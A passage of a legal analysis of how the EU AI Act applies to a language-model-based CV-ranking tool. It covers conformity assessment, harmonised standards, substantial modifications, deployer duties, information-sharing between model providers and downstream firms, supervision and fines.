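Under Article 14, the people overseeing the tool must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, ignore or reverse its results, and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The firm can build some oversight measures into the product and specify others for the employer to carry out.

In the ranking tool, the firm could show the full CV beside the score and add some low-ranked applicants to every batch the recruiter reviews. Neither change requires information about the model. But the firm cannot give a recruiter with 400 applications enough time to read them. It can only state in the instructions what training and time the review requires, and test the tool with recruiters working under realistic conditions. If the firm relies on human review in its file without such a test, it is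 assuming that the review works.

### Quality management and internal control

Article 17 requires a quality management system with written procedures for design, testing, data management, risk management, incident reporting and modifications. The system must also set out who is accountable for each task. If a firm rents its model, the procedures would need to cover what happens when the supplier announces a new version or retires an old one. The Digital Omnibus lets all small and medium-sized enterprises comply in a simplified way, an option previously limited to the smallest companies.

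The firm can then carry out the conformity assessment under Annex VI, which consists of three checks:

- that the quality management system complies with Article 17;
- that the technical documentation shows compliance with Articles 8 to 15;
- that the actual design process and the plan for monitoring after release match the documentation.

If the tool passes, the firm signs an EU declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years with the technical documentation. It adds the CE mark, which can be digital for software-only products, and registers itself and the tool in the EU database. Police and migration systems go into a non-public section of the database.

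After release, the firm must collect and analyse data on how the tool performs. The employer holds much of the useful information, such as whom it interviewed and hired, so the firm needs to arrange access to it. If the tool does not comply, the firm must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The firm must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them. These include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a discriminatory ranking could qualify even if nobody suffers physical harm.

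### The state of harmonised standards

Harmonised standards would give the firm a more definite target, and a firm that follows them is presumed to comply. Following a standard is voluntary, but a firm that does not follow one has to describe its own solution in the technical documentation.

According to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), an article on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es, the Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the Official Journal had cited the quality management standard, EN 18286:2026. The table combines the list of drafts in Nannini and colleagues with the progress reported in the European Parliament briefing.

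| Standard | Subject | Article | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Published |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | In development |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | In development |
| prEN 18283 | Bias management | 10 | In development |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12–14 | In development |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | In development |
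| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | In development |

A firm that follows EN 18286 therefore gains a presumption about its procedures, but not about whether the ranking tool is accurate or fair. The standards bodies had aimed to finish the remaining work in the last quarter of 2026. To save time, they decided that six of the most delayed drafts could go straight to publication after a positive vote at the public enquiry stage. The risk management draft reached the Commission in December 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The draft covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. Its revised scope was still awaiting approval in February 2026.

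Even once they are published, the missing standards may not settle the hardest questions. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy standard to describe how to choose and document metrics but leave the acceptable error rate to each provider. There is also no standard for the model itself, and according to the European Parliament briefing, the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models as of October 2026. The Commission instead refers model providers to a code of practice, which does not give the same presumption of conformity.

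The drafting process has also drawn criticism. Nannini and colleagues could describe most of the drafts only in outline because their contents are confidential. In November, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Job applicants have little chance to comment on a draft they cannot read, even though a standard on bias could influence how much unequal treatment the provider of a hiring tool tolerates.

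### Why biometric systems are different

Within Annex III, Article 43 reserves outside assessment for biometric systems. Internal control is enough for the others, including hiring tools, tools that assist judges, and police software that evaluates evidence without using biometrics. According to the Act's recitals, legislators limited outside assessment, at least for an initial period, because professional certifiers have experience mainly in product safety and Annex III systems create different kinds of risk. If a system falls under both Annex III and EU product law, the procedure in the product law applies.

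A provider of a biometric system can choose between internal control and a notified body only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission can adopt when standards are lacking. Otherwise it must use a notified body. Since the only published standard concerns quality management, a provider today could not rely on standards to qualify for internal control. This may change before the duties apply.

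The Annex VII procedure, which involves a notified body, is more demanding. The body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, obtains access to the datasets and can run its own tests. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters. A downstream provider that uses a model through an API cannot grant that access, so the model provider would have to cooperate directly with the notified body.

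In some cases a public authority replaces the notified body. If the police, an immigration authority or an asylum authority will use a biometric system, the market surveillance authority, which is often the data protection authority for these systems, carries out the assessment. The Commission's AI Office supervises many systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the provider of the underlying model. Under the European Union's amending regulation, the Commission is responsible for any outside assessment these systems need.

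### Arguments for and against self-assessment

Supporters of self-assessment can point out that the firm knows its tool better than any inspector, and that few outside bodies have experience testing hiring software. Member states' delays in setting up the responsible authorities also suggest that requiring outside bodies would have led to long queues. If the firm changes its prompt every month, an outside body would also have to decide each time whether the change required its approval. Self-assessment leaves the firm fully responsible, since it cannot blame a certifier for missing a fault.

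The main objection is that the firm profits from a favourable result. It also makes the judgments that the result depends on, including who counts as a suitable applicant, how large a gap between groups is acceptable and whether a later change is substantial. Applicants have no general right to read the technical documentation, and the public database gives only basic information, so a weak assessment may go unnoticed until an authority asks for the documentation.

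Much therefore depends on those authorities. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) interviewed providers and deployers of high-risk systems and called for oversight bodies to have enough money, staff and technical support. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports a similar argument about general-purpose models, with three organisations writing to EU leaders to ask for more public capacity to check what model providers declare about themselves.

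An outside assessor would reduce the conflict of interest, but it would receive the same incomplete file from the software firm and would learn more about the model only if the model provider cooperated. For the ranking tool, independent tests on realistic CVs might be more useful than a second review of the paperwork. The Act allows the Commission to take a stricter approach by extending the notified-body procedure to other Annex III uses, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether enough qualified bodies exist.

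### When a change requires a new assessment

Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if only the current customer continues to use the tool. But Schnurr points to the Blue Guide, under which a manufacturer need not repeat tests or rewrite documents for aspects that the change does not affect. Schnurr wants the Commission's guidance to cover changes to the model, the surrounding system, safeguards such as filters, and human oversight and other organisational arrangements.

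#### The vendor replaces the model

The software firm moves its tool to a newer version of the language model. The prompt and interface stay the same, but the scores change. In Schnurr's version of this case, the new model significantly affects the tool's accuracy. The replacement probably counts as a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate it, because the firm can no longer rely on its earlier tests of accuracy and bias. This is true even if average accuracy improves, since the new model may still be worse for one group.

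Sometimes the provider changes the model without the firm's involvement. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change to the system after release and does not specify who must make it. On that wording, an update behind the API could require the firm to do a new assessment. The firm can reduce this risk by using a fixed version of the model, where the provider offers one, and by signing a contract that requires the provider to give advance notice of changes.

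#### The employer lowers the shortlist cut-off

Suppose an employer lowers the score an applicant needs for an interview from 80 to 70. More people will get interviews, but the change can also affect how the tool treats different groups, as in this invented example with 500 men and 500 women.

| Cut-off | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Women's rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 (10%) | 40 (8%) | 80% |
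| 70 | 150 (30%) | 90 (18%) | 60% |

More women get an interview than before, but their chances relative to men's have fallen. As with the retailer's change to its settings, the result depends on whether the first assessment covered the new cut-off. The simplest solution is for the firm to limit the settings menu to the range it has tested.

#### The firm replaces a filter

The firm replaces the filter that removes applicants' names with one that also removes addresses, photographs and club memberships. It expects less bias, but the new filter might delete relevant experience, such as years spent coaching a women's team. The firm based its risk assessment partly on the old filter, so the tests of that filter do not apply to the new one.

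Fixing a spelling mistake in a filter rule would be routine maintenance. Replacing a simple word list with a second language model is much more likely to be substantial, because the new filter can fail in ways the firm has never assessed. The same issue arises if an employer stops having recruiters look at low-ranked applicants, because this removes a safeguard the assessment relied on, even though the software is unchanged.

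#### Changes planned in advance

A firm can avoid many new assessments by planning ahead, because a change foreseen in the first assessment is not a substantial modification. Article 43(4) states this rule expressly for systems that continue to learn after release, provided the technical documentation describes the changes. The ranking tool does not learn from use, so the firm would rely on the general definition of substantial modification.

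For a model replacement, the plan might specify which family of models the firm will use, which tests each new version must pass and what limits apply. For example, the firm could require that no group's shortlisting rate move by more than two percentage points. A version that stays within the limits can replace the old one without a new assessment, although the firm still has to update its documentation. A plan that allowed "any future model" would specify almost nothing in advance. Schnurr notes that changes beyond the limits of the original risk assessment could create new risks.

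Even a planned change to a model can cause problems for those who rely on its output. Schnurr describes a hospital where one vendor recalibrates its risk score under an approved plan. Other vendors' systems use that score, and the update may take them outside the range their vendors tested. In hiring, an employer's cut-off score of 80 may suit the old model but select far too few people under the new one.

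Small updates can also add up to a substantial change, and Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check for this. Nannini and colleagues argue that high-risk AI agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways the provider cannot trace.

### What the employer must do

Article 26 gives the employer its own duties, but these do not include repeating the firm's assessment. The employer must use the tool according to the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. For example, an employer that uploaded only the second page of each CV would be at fault even if the tool worked correctly.

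The employer must also monitor the tool. If it has reason to believe that the tool poses a risk to fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the firm and the authority. It must report a serious incident to the firm immediately. Applicants have a right to know that the employer is using a high-risk system in decisions about them. Before using the system on existing staff, the employer must inform them and their representatives. Public authorities must also register their use, and they may not use a system that its provider has not registered.

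### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a high-risk system. The original wording of *Article 27*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers public bodies, private entities that provide public services, and deployers of certain systems for credit scoring and insurance. A city council that uses the ranking tool to recruit staff is therefore covered, but a private retailer that uses it to hire cashiers is not. Police forces and courts that use listed systems are also covered.

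The duty is less clear for private companies that provide public services. It depends on the type of organisation deploying the system, and the article does not expressly limit it to systems that form part of the public service. A private hospital that treats public patients might therefore have to assess a tool it uses only to recruit nurses.

The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups the system may affect and what harm it might cause them. It must also explain its arrangements for human oversight and complaints. It can draw on the provider's instructions and, in similar cases, on earlier assessments. In practice, the council would need the software firm's accuracy figures for different groups, and those depend on the firm's own tests of a model it did not build.

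Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, proposed elements for a model template soon after the Act's adoption. The official draft followed on 16 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The AI Office wrote the draft with help from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. It is a questionnaire that follows the structure of Article 27, and an explanatory notice covers questions such as which deployers have to complete it. The consultation runs until 15 January 2027, and the Office has invited deployers to test the draft on their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and send the results to the market surveillance authority.

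*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), a paper by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, criticises the duty for its narrow scope and minimal procedural safeguards. The narrow scope matters particularly in hiring. Most private employers will have to monitor the ranking tool and tell applicants about it, but Article 27 does not require them to consider beforehand how it might affect applicants' rights.

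## What the model's maker must disclose to those who build on it

The software firm can test its ranking tool from outside, but only the model provider knows how the model was trained and where it tends to fail. The AI Act gives a downstream provider three possible rights to that information.

| Provision | Who owes the information | Who can ask for it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(b) and Annex XII | Provider of a general-purpose model | A company that intends to build the model into a system | A standard documentation package |
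| Article 25(2) | First provider of a finished system | A company that has since become the provider of that system | Documentation, known weaknesses and test access, unless the first provider ruled out high-risk use |
| Article 25(4) | Supplier of a system, model, tool or service used in a high-risk system | Provider of the high-risk system | Whatever the written agreement between them specifies |

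The software firm's tool had no earlier provider, so the firm has no claim under Article 25(2) and relies on the other two provisions. An employer that turns a finished chat assistant into a ranking tool can invoke Article 25(2), but probably not Article 53(1)(b), which covers companies that integrate a model.

Article 53 already applies, but Article 25 belongs to the chapter on high-risk systems, whose duties start for hiring tools in December 2027. If the firm wants an assessed tool on sale when those duties start, it must do most of its testing before it can invoke Article 25.

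### The package for companies that integrate a model

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a model provider to write documentation for integrators, keep it up to date and make it available. The documentation must give integrators a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, enable them to comply with their own obligations under the Act, and contain at least the items in Annex XII.

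The duty to enable compliance could be very broad, since the provider of a hiring tool has obligations on bias, accuracy, logging and oversight. But Annex XII is a short list. The words "at a minimum" suggest that the list is not the whole duty, though model providers have an interest in treating it as complete. Recital 101 supports both a broad and a narrow reading, because it justifies the duty by integrators' need to fulfil their obligations but calls for "proportionate" transparency.

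Model providers can rely on the EU's code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Its transparency chapter, in the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), covers Annex XII and part of Annex XI, which lists the documentation for authorities. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) calls the code's template, the Model Documentation Form, a natural starting point for providers of high-risk systems. But the form is the same for every general-purpose model, whether or not anyone uses it for hiring, so Schnurr expects some obligations to require more than the form covers.

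The entries that the law makes compulsory for integrators are those in the European Commission's *Annex XII*. Several of them matter for a hiring or court tool:

- **Intended tasks and suitable systems.** If the model provider names recruitment here, the software firm has evidence that the provider foresaw the use. An entry such as "analysing documents" tells it very little.
- **Acceptable use policy.** This tells the firm whether the model provider permits hiring or police uses at all.
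- **Input formats and maximum size.** One CV will rarely exceed a current model's limit, but 400 CVs in a single request might, and the model could then compare applicants on incomplete information.
- **Data used for training, testing and validation.** The provider must describe the type and origin of the data and how it curated them. A company building a research tool for Slovenian judges would want to know whether the model had seen Slovenian judgments, but an entry such as "public legal texts" might satisfy the wording without answering that.

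The other entries include the release date, the licence, software versions, the architecture and the number of parameters. They help with integration and record-keeping but contain almost no information about how the model treats applicants.

Annex XII does not list test results. The model provider must record its evaluation results in a separate file under Article 53(1)(a), but it has to provide that file only to the AI Office and national authorities, on request. An authority could therefore know more about the model inside the ranking tool than the firm that signed the tool's declaration of conformity does.

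### What the ranking tool's file still lacks

The table compares some of what the firm must put in its own technical documentation under Annex IV with what it receives under Annex XII. The Annex IV items come from the European Commission's *Annex IV* and Mishcon de Reya's copy of it.

| Annex IV item for the ranking tool | What Annex XII provides | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and version of the tool | The model's intended tasks and release date | Advance notice of model updates |
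| Interaction with other software | Integration instructions and software versions | Usually little |
| Origin and selection of training data | Type, origin and curation of the data | Whether the data included CVs or hiring decisions, and whose |
| Expected overall accuracy | Nothing | Accuracy at ranking applicants |
| Accuracy for specific groups | Nothing | Error rates by sex, age, ethnic origin or disability for this task |
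| Foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of discrimination | No specific entry | Known failures, such as weak results on Finnish CVs |
| Human oversight measures | Nothing | The firm's own design and tests |

Smaller companies may supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the Commission must create under the AI Act. The form reduces their paperwork but does not give them any more information about the model.

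The model provider could not supply all the missing information, because error rates for this task depend on the firm's prompt and its customers' applicants. But it might know that the model performs worse in some languages, or that a new version is more sensitive to career breaks.

With a list of the model's known weaknesses, the firm would know where to test more heavily and could avoid a lot of searching. The test for one detail that signals an applicant's sex took 299 pairs of CVs. Covering ten such details in the EU's 24 official languages would take 240 tests, or 71,760 pairs and 143,520 requests to the model. Even then, if the true failure rate were exactly 1% in every combination, about 12 of the 240 tests would show no failures by chance.

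*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) presents the model provider's duty as wider than this. It describes Article 53 as requiring model providers to document "foreseeable unintended outcomes", but that phrase is absent from Article 53 and appears in Annex IV, which applies to the provider of the high-risk system. Teichmann also compares the package to a model card, a standard summary that reports performance across subgroups. A model provider may publish one, but Annex XII does not require subgroup results.

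Paul and Nandy (2026) argue in *Governance-as-Code* that the downstream company can rely on the public summary of training content that model providers must publish under Article 53(1)(d). The company would then document only the data it controls, such as fine-tuning data and any documents the system looks up while running. Their compliance software checks that the summary exists and is machine-readable. This division is practical and fits the narrow reading of Article 10. But no rule in Article 25 allows the downstream company to rely on the summary, and a summary can pass both checks without revealing anything about bias.

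### Cooperation from the first provider of a system

Article 25(2) covers cases where a company takes over the provider's role for a finished system. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #7* (2024), the 2024 version required the first provider to cooperate closely and to supply the necessary information and the technical access that could reasonably be expected. The firm's example is a chatbot that someone else puts into service for recruitment or credit scoring.

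The July 2026 amendment keeps the general duty and adds detail. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the duty includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with Article 16, which lists the obligations of a high-risk provider;
- known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

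This change helps the new provider. Under the old wording, a vendor could argue that failure modes were not "necessary information". That argument is now harder to make, at least where the failure modes matter to the assessment.

The documentation item is harder to apply. The vendor of an ordinary chat assistant never had to write an Annex IV file, because its product was not high-risk. The documents it already has may not be "sufficient", but having to write new ones would create substantial work for the vendor because one customer decided to use the assistant for hiring. The amendment does not specify whether the vendor must write new documents, and it sets no deadline, format or price.

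The duty to report limitations also covers only known ones. A vendor that has never tested its assistant on CVs may have no limitations to report for that use. Test access may then be more useful, particularly if it lets the employer keep the model version constant and submit thousands of CVs without reaching the normal usage limits. The word "targeted" suggests access for a particular test, not a general right to inspect the model's parameters.

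The duty works best where the system was already high-risk. For example, if a retailer extends a vendor's assessed hiring tool to promotions, the vendor should already have an Annex IV file and test results for applicants. The retailer would still need to test the tool on promotion decisions, but it could compare the new results with those for applicants.

### How a vendor can opt out

Article 25(2) does not apply if the first provider "has clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The first provider then does not have to cooperate with the new provider or give it documentation. The amendment keeps this exception from the 2024 Act, so a first provider can avoid all three of the new items by excluding high-risk use.

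The exception makes sense only for systems that are not yet high-risk. A vendor that sells an assessed hiring tool can hardly specify that nobody may turn it into a high-risk system, because it already is one. The retailer in the promotion example therefore keeps its right to cooperation, as does a recruitment agency that rebrands the tool.

The exception also states that "this paragraph" does not apply, and the same paragraph contains the rule that the first provider stops being the provider of the repurposed system. Read literally, a vendor that forbids the use of its system for hiring would escape the duty to cooperate but might remain a provider alongside the employer. Lawmakers probably did not intend that result, because the rest of the exception mentions only cooperation and documentation.

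#### The incentive to exclude hiring

A vendor has two reasons to exclude hiring from an assistant's permitted uses. A consistent exclusion helps keep the assistant from being high-risk under paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines, and under Article 25(2) it ends the vendor's duty to help anyone who uses the assistant for hiring anyway.

An employer that ignores a vendor's exclusion of high-risk use may have to carry out a full conformity assessment with no right to the vendor's help. It has the same legal duties as an employer that repurposes an assistant whose vendor said nothing about high-risk use, but it has less information.

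The exception is reasonable because, without it, a customer could impose work on a vendor by breaking the vendor's terms. It may also discourage misuse, since an employer that cannot get the documentation has a good reason to buy a proper hiring tool instead. But it deters only employers that know they have become providers, and a recruiter who starts using the company's office assistant to compare candidates is unlikely to have thought about Article 25.

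It is also unclear what makes an exclusion valid. One plain sentence in the terms of service might be enough to count as "clearly specified". But if the vendor's advertising contradicts that sentence, the opt-out would not help, because under paragraph 12 the vendor would already be the provider of a high-risk system.

#### What an employer can still obtain

Suppose an employer turns an assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants even though the vendor has validly excluded use in hiring. The employer can still read the public summary of the model's training content and test the assistant through its ordinary interface. It might also invoke Article 25(4), which covers suppliers of an "AI system" and has no opt-out. The vendor would reply that this reading makes the exception in Article 25(2) pointless. A court could reconcile the two by applying Article 25(4) only where the supplier had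 agreed to the high-risk use, but the text contains no such limit.

If the employer instead built its own ranking tool on a model, it would be an integrator with a right to the Annex XII package. That right to information is clearer than any it would have after repurposing the finished assistant.

When the assistant and the model come from different companies, even a willing vendor may have little to disclose, because it may not have full access to information about the model. Schnurr gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot, which uses OpenAI's GPT model.

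### What a usage policy changes

A model provider's usage policy works differently from the opt-out in Article 25(2), which covers systems and not models. Neither Article 53(1)(b) nor Article 25(4) contains an exception for uses that the model provider has forbidden. If a policy bans using the model for hiring and the software firm builds its ranking tool anyway, the firm still seems to have its rights under both articles.

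They would be hard to use, though, because the firm would have to tell the model provider what it is building, and the provider could then close its account for breach of contract. The firm therefore has good reason not to ask, and so assesses the tool with less information.

A model provider that allows its model to be used for hiring, on condition that a person reviews every result, has foreseen and accepted that use. The condition does not change the hiring tool's classification, but the provider would find it harder to refuse a request for information about known bias in CV scoring. The provider might also cite the condition if something goes wrong.

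Within the listed policing uses, a policy might allow a police force to search and summarise case files but forbid predictions about whether a particular person will reoffend. The company building the search tool would then have to watch for requests such as "which of these suspects is most dangerous?" Such requests would breach the policy and could also bring the tool under another entry in Annex III.

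If the policy does not mention hiring or policing, the firm cannot assume that the model provider has considered either use. The firm should ask before building, because a later ban could force it to replace the model and perhaps repeat the assessment.

### The written agreement with suppliers

Article 25(4) is the software firm's most promising route to the missing information. It requires the firm and its supplier to specify in writing the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the firm needs to comply fully with the Act. What the firm needs is judged by the generally acknowledged state of the art.

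The 2026 amendment adds "AI model" to the list of things a supplier may provide. Schnurr had already treated models as a kind of component under the earlier text. That text's exemption for free and open-source components also did not apply to general-purpose models, an exception that would have been unnecessary if the paragraph had not covered them. The amendment therefore does more to rule out the argument that models fall outside the paragraph than to create a new duty.

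Schnurr works through the high-risk requirements and suggests what suppliers might share for each. Applied to the ranking tool, these suggestions would lead to an agreement covering:

- the intended purpose of the model and any risks the provider has identified and reduced;
- data quality checks, known gaps in the data and the results of any bias tests;
- average performance, how far it varies between contexts, and what makes it worse;
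- updates, newly discovered weaknesses and available fixes;
- which logs the model provider keeps and when the firm can see them;
- serious incidents involving the model, including those in other customers' systems.

The last item could matter a great deal if, for example, another customer discovers that the model gives lower scores to people who have taken parental leave. Without a clause on incidents, the software firm might learn about the problem months later, from its own applicants. The firm must report serious incidents involving its own tool, but the Act's reporting rules do not require the model provider to help with an investigation. Schnurr concludes that any such duty has to come from Article 25(4).

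Schnurr also distinguishes information that a supplier sends unprompted from information that it provides on request. The supplier should report updates and incidents unprompted, because the firm cannot ask about an update it has never heard of. The supplier can wait for the firm to ask about a particular pattern, such as low scores for foreign degrees.

Many firms will have little power to negotiate any of this. A start-up that rents a model through an online form usually accepts the provider's standard terms. Article 25(4) allows the AI Office to publish voluntary template terms for these contracts, which could give small firms a text to cite when they negotiate. A large model provider could still refuse those terms and offer an agreement with fewer commitments.

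#### When there is no direct contract

The firm may rent the model through a cloud company and have no contract with the model provider. Article 25(4) appears to require a separate agreement with each supplier, which Schnurr considers impractical in long supply chains. For example, an AI agent might call a search engine while running, and the search company would not know that its results were influencing a hiring decision.

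Schnurr proposes that each company request information from the company it already has a contract with, so the software firm would ask the cloud company, which would ask the model provider. This would be far more manageable, but Article 25(4) does not clearly require the model provider to answer the cloud company, because the cloud company is not itself the provider of a high-risk system. The cloud company would therefore need its own contractual right to the information.

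### Open-source models

The Act's two provisions that the software firm can use have different rules for open-source models. Article 53(2) exempts a model from the documentation duties if its licence allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute it, and if its parameters, architecture and usage information are public. The provider must still publish the training summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, a category for the most powerful models. Teichmann links this category to a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, and the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier fine-tuning example would fall below it.

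Article 25(4) exempts open-source tools and components but expressly excludes general-purpose models from the exemption. The provider of an exempt open model therefore still appears to owe the software firm a written agreement, even though it owes integrators no Annex XII package. It is hard to see how this would work when the firm downloads the model from a public website. The licence is in writing but will rarely specify any assistance.

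In practice, the firm loses less than this suggests, because it can keep one version of an open model indefinitely, log everything and run as many tests as it can afford without the model provider's help. But it cannot reconstruct the training data from the parameters, and there may be nobody to tell it about failures in other companies' systems.

A licence term that bans using the model for hiring could also affect the exemption. The exemption requires the licence to allow "usage", and a licence that forbids one use arguably does not fully meet that condition. A model provider that added the ban to avoid association with high-risk uses might therefore lose the exemption and have to provide the documentation.

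### Trade secrets

Article 53(1)(b) requires disclosure "without prejudice" to the protection of intellectual property and trade secrets. Article 25(5) applies the same protection to paragraphs 2 and 3 of Article 25 but not to paragraph 4, which covers written agreements. This looks like an oversight, since paragraph 3 concerns product manufacturers and requires no disclosure. Schnurr points out that Recital 88 extends the protection to suppliers in general, although a recital has less force than an article.

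The proviso does not allow a model provider to withhold everything it would prefer to keep private, though some conflicts between disclosure and confidentiality are real. A provider may regard performance data as commercially sensitive, but the firm needs the data to assess accuracy. Details of security weaknesses would help the firm protect its tool, but would also help an attacker who obtained them.

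A confidentiality agreement will often be enough. For more sensitive material, Schnurr suggests having an independent third party check the information and give the firm only its conclusion. For instance, the third party could confirm that the model provider had tested for ethnic bias without revealing the test questions. The firm would still have to produce its own accuracy figures for each group.

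Sending the information to a public authority instead would be a bigger change, because the duty in Article 25(4) is owed to the provider of the high-risk system. Schnurr thinks official guidance could permit this, but it would help the firm only if the authority accepted a file with the relevant part missing.

### Proposals for dividing the duties

Teichmann proposes four principles for assigning responsibility. A company should have more responsibility if it controls the relevant part of the system, can foresee the harm, benefits from the system and is able to act. In cases of doubt, Teichmann would ask who controls the aspect of the model that causes the problem and who can fix it.

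A hiring tool that ranks applicants might mark down those with career breaks. The model provider controls the training and could reduce the bias there. The software firm can foresee that career breaks matter in hiring, and it can remove dates from CVs or change the prompt. The employer sees who gets an interview. All three benefit from the tool. The principles support sharing the work, and they make a good case for disclosure, because the firm cannot address a weakness that only the model provider knows about. They do not establish who has to act first, or what happens when the company with the most control is not the one best able to foresee the harm.

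Schnurr relies on contracts instead. A supplier would have duties under Article 25(4) only if it had a direct contract with the provider of the high-risk system concerning that system. The supplier could exclude high-risk use in its terms, but the exclusion would not protect it if it knew of and accepted such use, or marketed its product for it. The provider could ask only for information it needs to meet a specific obligation. The more a supplier's product affects the risks of the finished system, the more the provider could ask for.

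Suppliers have a serious case against an open-ended duty, and Schnurr sets much of it out. A company with many customers could receive so many vague requests that handling them would delay the legitimate ones. If the duty looks uncertain or excessive, suppliers may withdraw from high-risk fields, including medicine, where AI could do a lot of good. Rules written for high-risk systems could also end up applying to anyone who sells software or data online.

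Limiting each request to a specific obligation removes much of the burden on model providers. A firm building a hiring tool could ask whether the model scores CVs differently in Finnish, because the answer bears on the firm's duties on accuracy and bias. A request for everything the provider has on bias would be too broad. The provider's work also need not grow with the number of customers, since it can write one list of known weaknesses and give it to every company that builds a hiring tool.

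The requirement for a direct contract about the particular system is harder to defend. The amended Article 25(4) contains no such condition, and a standard API contract may not mention hiring. Under this requirement, a model provider could avoid the duty by selling through a cloud company or by not asking what its customers build, even if only it had information about a weakness that affects thousands of applicants.

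## Who pays or is fined under EU law, and where claims fail

If the software firm approves a weak assessment of its ranking tool, or the model provider withholds information, a public authority can order changes and impose a fine. Fines go to public budgets, so an applicant who wants compensation must bring her own claim, mostly under laws that predate the use of language models to rank CVs.

### Who supervises the system and who supervises the model

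National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems, while the Commission supervises models through its AI Office. The July 2026 amendments made the AI Office the sole supervisor of providers whose systems are built on a general-purpose model developed by the same corporate group. The exceptions include systems for the administration of justice. The Office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms, which could include a candidate-matching feature on a site such as LinkedIn.

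| Case | Who supervises the provider | Who supervises the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| The software firm's ranking tool, built on another company's model | National authority | National authority |
| A ranking tool that a model provider builds on its own model | AI Office | National authority, unless the employer belongs to the same group |
| A tool for judges that a model provider builds on its own model | National authority | National authority |
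| A police evidence tool that a model provider builds on its own model | AI Office | National authority |

A national authority investigating the software firm may find that the unfair scores come from the model, which the authority does not supervise. Under Article 75(3) in Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, if the authority has made all appropriate efforts but cannot finish its investigation without information about the model, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access. The Office must then supply, within 30 days, any information it considers relevant. The authority could therefore obtain facts that the software firm did not have when it signed its declaration of conformity.

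### What an authority can do about a hiring tool

Under Article 79, an authority that has sufficient reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. That is little time for a firm that must first find out from its model provider what went wrong. A completed conformity assessment does not prevent such an order, and Article 82 lets an authority demand changes even to a system that meets every requirement but still presents a risk.

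Article 80 covers systems that a provider has wrongly exempted from the high-risk rules. For example, a firm might register its product as a searchable CV database, which is an exempt use, although the product also ranks candidates. According to the European Commission's *Article 80*, the authority can start from the product's entry in the EU database, evaluate the product against the exemption conditions and order the firm to comply by a set date. The firm faces a fine if it misses the date or misclassified the product to avoid the rules. If the firm made an honest mistake and corrects it in time, it does not face a fine under Article 80 itself.

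The procedure applies only where the provider relied on the exemptions in Article 6(3). It does not clearly cover a vendor of a general assistant who maintains that hiring was never an intended purpose, or an employer who turned that assistant into a ranking tool without realizing that this made it a provider under the law. To act in those cases, an authority would need to use Article 79, which requires a reason to suspect a risk.

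artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80* gives 2 August 2026 as the procedure's starting date. But the classification rules and requirements behind it start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, so no authority can yet enforce any high-risk duty against a hiring, policing or court tool. Until then, authorities can act on other parts of the Act, such as the banned practices in Article 5.

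Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article gives the complainant no right to a decision or to compensation. Article 77 may help applicants more, because it lets a public equality body obtain a system's documentation through the authority. If the documents are not enough to establish whether discrimination occurred, the equality body can ask the authority to organise technical testing, which a rejected applicant could hardly do alone.

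### How large the fines can be

Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 99 penalties* lists three maximum fines: €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information. In each case, the higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized enterprises. The 2026 amendments extend the lower figure to "small mid-caps" for the last two categories. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes these as companies with fewer than 750 staff and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

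A software firm with a turnover of €8 million can be fined at most 3% of that, or €240,000, for a faulty assessment. A retailer with a turnover of €2 billion that ignores the instructions for the firm's tool could be fined up to €60 million. Member states decide how far fines apply to public bodies, so a police force or court may face none.

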